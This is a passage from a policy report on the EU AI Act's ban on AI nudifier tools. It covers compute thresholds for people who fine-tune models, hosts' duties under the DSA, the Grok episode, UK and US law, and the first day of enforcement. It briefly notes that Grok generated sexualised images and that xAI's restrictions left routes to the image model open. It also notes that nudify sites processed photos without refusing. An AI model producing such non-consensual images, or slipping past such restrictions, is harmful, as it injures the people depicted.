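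Models released before December 2026 raise a further problem. The Act defines placing on the market as making something available for the first time, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has been available since 2022. Its original publisher could argue that it finished placing the model on the market four years before the ban. Anyone who builds a new app on the old model today could not make that argument.

### The one-third rule for people who modify models

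A different part of the AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The provider must document the model, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

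Someone who modifies such a model can also become a provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) describes the Commission's guidelines on this, dated 18 July 2025, as non-binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

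By a rough calculation, an adapter falls far below either threshold. The calculation uses the 15 minutes that Hawkins and colleagues cite for an adapter and the 150,000 hours of card time documented for Stable Diffusion 1.1. It assumes that both used Nvidia A100 data-centre cards running at 40% of their maximum speed of 312 trillion operations a second.

| Training | Time on one card | Operations |
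|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | 15 minutes | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 150,000 hours | 6.7 × 10²² |
| One third of Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 50,000 hours | 2.2 × 10²² |
| Fixed threshold, one third of 10²³ | 74,000 hours | 3.3 × 10²² |

The hobbyist would have used about 1/200,000 of the computing needed to become a provider, or about 1/300,000 under the fixed threshold. These figures assume a short training run, but even eight cards running for a day would use only 192 card-hours, about 1/260 of the lower threshold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so most heavier modifications would also fall below one third.

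On the same assumptions, training Stable Diffusion 1.1 took fewer than 10²³ operations, so the first model in the most widely misused family of image models might not have counted as a general-purpose model. The margin is small, however, and training would have exceeded the threshold if the cards had run at 60% of their top speed.

The rule also applies to each modification separately. If Runpod's figure is right, Civitai's members trained 868,069 adapters a month on the site. At 15 minutes each, these would have taken about 217,000 GPU hours a month in total, more than four times the one-third threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1, but no individual member would have come near that threshold.

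The amount of computing used to train an adapter is a poor guide to whether it is harmful, since an adapter for drawing cattle may take as long to train as one for drawing the woman. The European Commission presents the threshold as a way to spare people who make minor changes from the obligations of a model provider, and did not design it to catch abuse. People who fall below the threshold are not exempt from the ban in Article 5, and a hobbyist who exceeded it would mainly have to write more documentation.

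### What hosts must do

A host's main duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. Under the DSA, a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it has to act promptly once it knows. Article 16 requires it to give people a way to report such content.

A report has to give the file's exact location, which the woman may not know. If she finds the adapter, the host may ask which law it breaks. Content is illegal under the DSA if it conflicts with EU or national law, so the host's duty to remove the adapter can depend on whether it counts as an AI system, which is uncertain. If it does, and its maker placed it on the market, Hugging Face has to remove it after a proper report. If the adapter isn't an AI system, she needs another legal basis.

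Data protection law may impose a duty. Shultz and colleagues regard a sexual deepfake of an identifiable politician as unlawful processing of her personal data, and the same could arguably be true of a file trained on a woman's photographs to reproduce her face. But they also say the law works badly in practice, because it depends on victims noticing and complaining, and many operators are anonymous or outside the EU.

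The DSA's strictest duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services create, including gender-based violence. Civitai's worldwide audience in late 2024 was far below that threshold. Shultz and colleagues make a similar point about the 200 sites they examined, which were mostly small and often outside the EU.

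On 2 December the Commission used the DSA to request information from Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked how nudify apps might reach people through their services, whether they had properly assessed the risk to women, and what they were doing to stop downloads, including by minors. The requests do not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

The Commission chose these companies because app stores are often the main way to reach nudify apps and search engines are another. This choice is reasonable for finished apps, but the announcement mentions no letter to Hugging Face or Civitai, which distribute the models, or to any payment firm or cloud company. Letters to those companies might have revealed more about who supplies the apps.

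### Grok as the opposite case

The ban is much easier to apply to Grok, because one company, xAI, trained the model, ran the chatbot and owned the social network where the pictures appeared. According to Köver, the largest wave of public attention to the problem came from the Grok episode of early 2026, rather than from any small nudify site.

xAI offered the public a finished AI system, so nobody would need to decide whether weights or an adapter count as one. It could see every request and change its filters within hours. After the first reports, it could not plausibly have called the pictures unforeseeable, so a case would mostly be about whether its safeguards were adequate. xAI would have had trouble showing that they were, because its January restrictions left other routes to the image model open.

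The regulation also puts such a case before a single authority when the AI system is built into a very large platform such as X, because the Commission then has the powers that a national authority would otherwise have. The Commission starts with the platform's risk assessments under the DSA, but can also investigate breaches of the AI Act directly. In the chain that led to the woman's picture, by contrast, one country's authority might pursue the Space's author and another country's might pursue the app operator, while the hobbyist lived outside the EU.

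Even so, the ban would not have stopped everything people did with Grok. It did not yet apply in January 2026, and it does not include sexualised pictures in which the person's intimate parts are covered. A company that owns the whole chain is easier to question, but some of the harm may still be legal.

### British and American law

Shultz and colleagues report that Britain and the United States now require platforms to take down AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, while neither the DSA nor the new EU ban sets a fixed deadline. The US requirement comes from the Take It Down Act.

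Those deadlines help once a picture is online and the woman has found it, but they don't apply to the adapter. The EU ban applies earlier, by making it illegal to supply the tool. Arkansas's law also applies to suppliers, and may reach further up the chain than the EU's because it expressly covers developers.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence of asking could apply to a member who pays for such a picture through a bounty. Both offences apply whether or not the person acted professionally, so British police could pursue private individuals whom the EU ban may miss, if they can identify them.

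### Proposals for regulating fine-tuners

Williams and colleagues set out three ways to deal with people who modify models. Lawmakers can regulate them directly, require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on other tools such as voluntary guidance and clearer rules on compensation. They expect rules for the original developers to be necessary, because those developers are few and usually well funded. They would also regulate fine-tuners, but only where a modification can raise risk to an unacceptable level and regulation would meaningfully reduce that risk.

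This approach is sensible for most kinds of AI, but it is hard to apply to image adapters because the developer of an open-weight model cannot reliably limit what fine-tuners do. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified examples of fine-tuners causing concrete harm. For image models, the celebrity adapters on Civitai are now much stronger evidence of risk, though not of how often people used them for abuse.

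Hacker and Holweg propose replacing a threshold based only on compute with a test that also considers consequences. A modifier would have to assess whether the change creates a new risk or worsens an existing one. If a serious risk alone were enough, the test would cover an adapter of the woman that took 15 minutes to train but not one for cattle. They would also treat anyone who becomes a new provider as a manufacturer under EU product liability law, so that injured people could claim compensation for defects. That might not help the woman, because an adapter that draws her accurately is working as its maker intended.

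They also suggest testing the original and modified models separately. If the original does not produce the harmful result under standard conditions, responsibility should usually fall on the person who modified it. In the case of the adapter made to depict the woman, the base model can't draw her face, so a test for pictures of her would clear its developer, but a test of whether it can undress a person in an uploaded photograph might not. Regulators would therefore need to test for the general ability as well as for images of the particular victim.

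Any rule for fine-tuners also has to be enforceable against thousands of people, many of them anonymous. Hosts are better placed to apply it, for example by requiring the proof of consent that Hawkins and colleagues suggested. Hacker and Holweg's proposed database of models and modifications would help if hosts accepted only registered adapters, but few people who make abusive adapters would volunteer the information.

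### Objections and the first day of enforcement

Critics disagree about whether the ban goes too far or not far enough. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions, warned lawmakers in April 2026 against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver's summary, the organisation was concerned that this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. The final text partly meets this objection by requiring developers to take only reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. But a small research group still can't tell from the text which safeguards are enough or whether the ban applies to its weights, so it may decide not to publish a harmless model.

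Shultz and colleagues think the ban is too narrow. They want it to cover gateway sites as well as open-weight models. Gateway sites show a woman's name and portrait next to a link to a nudify app. They would also require app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve, and make them liable for failing to prevent abuse. British law already takes this approach to bribery, making a company liable for failing to prevent it unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures.

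Their evidence comes from searches for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites. They report that about one in six of the women were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight women, about 3% of the female members, had manipulated sexual images online at the time. Most of the others appeared in search results for pages that no longer worked or on gateway sites, which supply no AI system and only point visitors to one. The one-in-six figure therefore overstates how many fake images the study found, but 22 members appeared on gateway sites, which supports the argument for covering those sites.

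Enforcement began slowly. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. NewsIreland.EU reports that the only site apparently offline was governed by Estonian law. One morning is too short to judge the authorities, but the operators had known about the deadline since July.

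Most of the sites used a checkbox or a pop-up warning to ask customers to confirm that they had consent. That is unlikely to satisfy recital 12, which calls for "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from the person in the picture. A checkbox records only what the customer claims, and the person in the picture would never see it.

At least two of the sites sent customers' photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's family of open-weight models. This is some of the first direct evidence of which models nudify sites use, although it relies on the operators' labels. An authority can act against the two sites, but because it is unclear whether the ban covers model weights released on their own, it may have no case against Alibaba unless it can show that the company supplied a system as well as a model.

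Mantzarlis also reports a test of ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None refused the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The journalists used an artificial picture to avoid violating anyone's privacy, but the ban protects only identifiable real people. An operator could therefore claim that the test showed nothing illegal, and even that its software would have rejected a photograph of a real woman. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or set up a legally protected test using photographs that real people have donated for the purpose.
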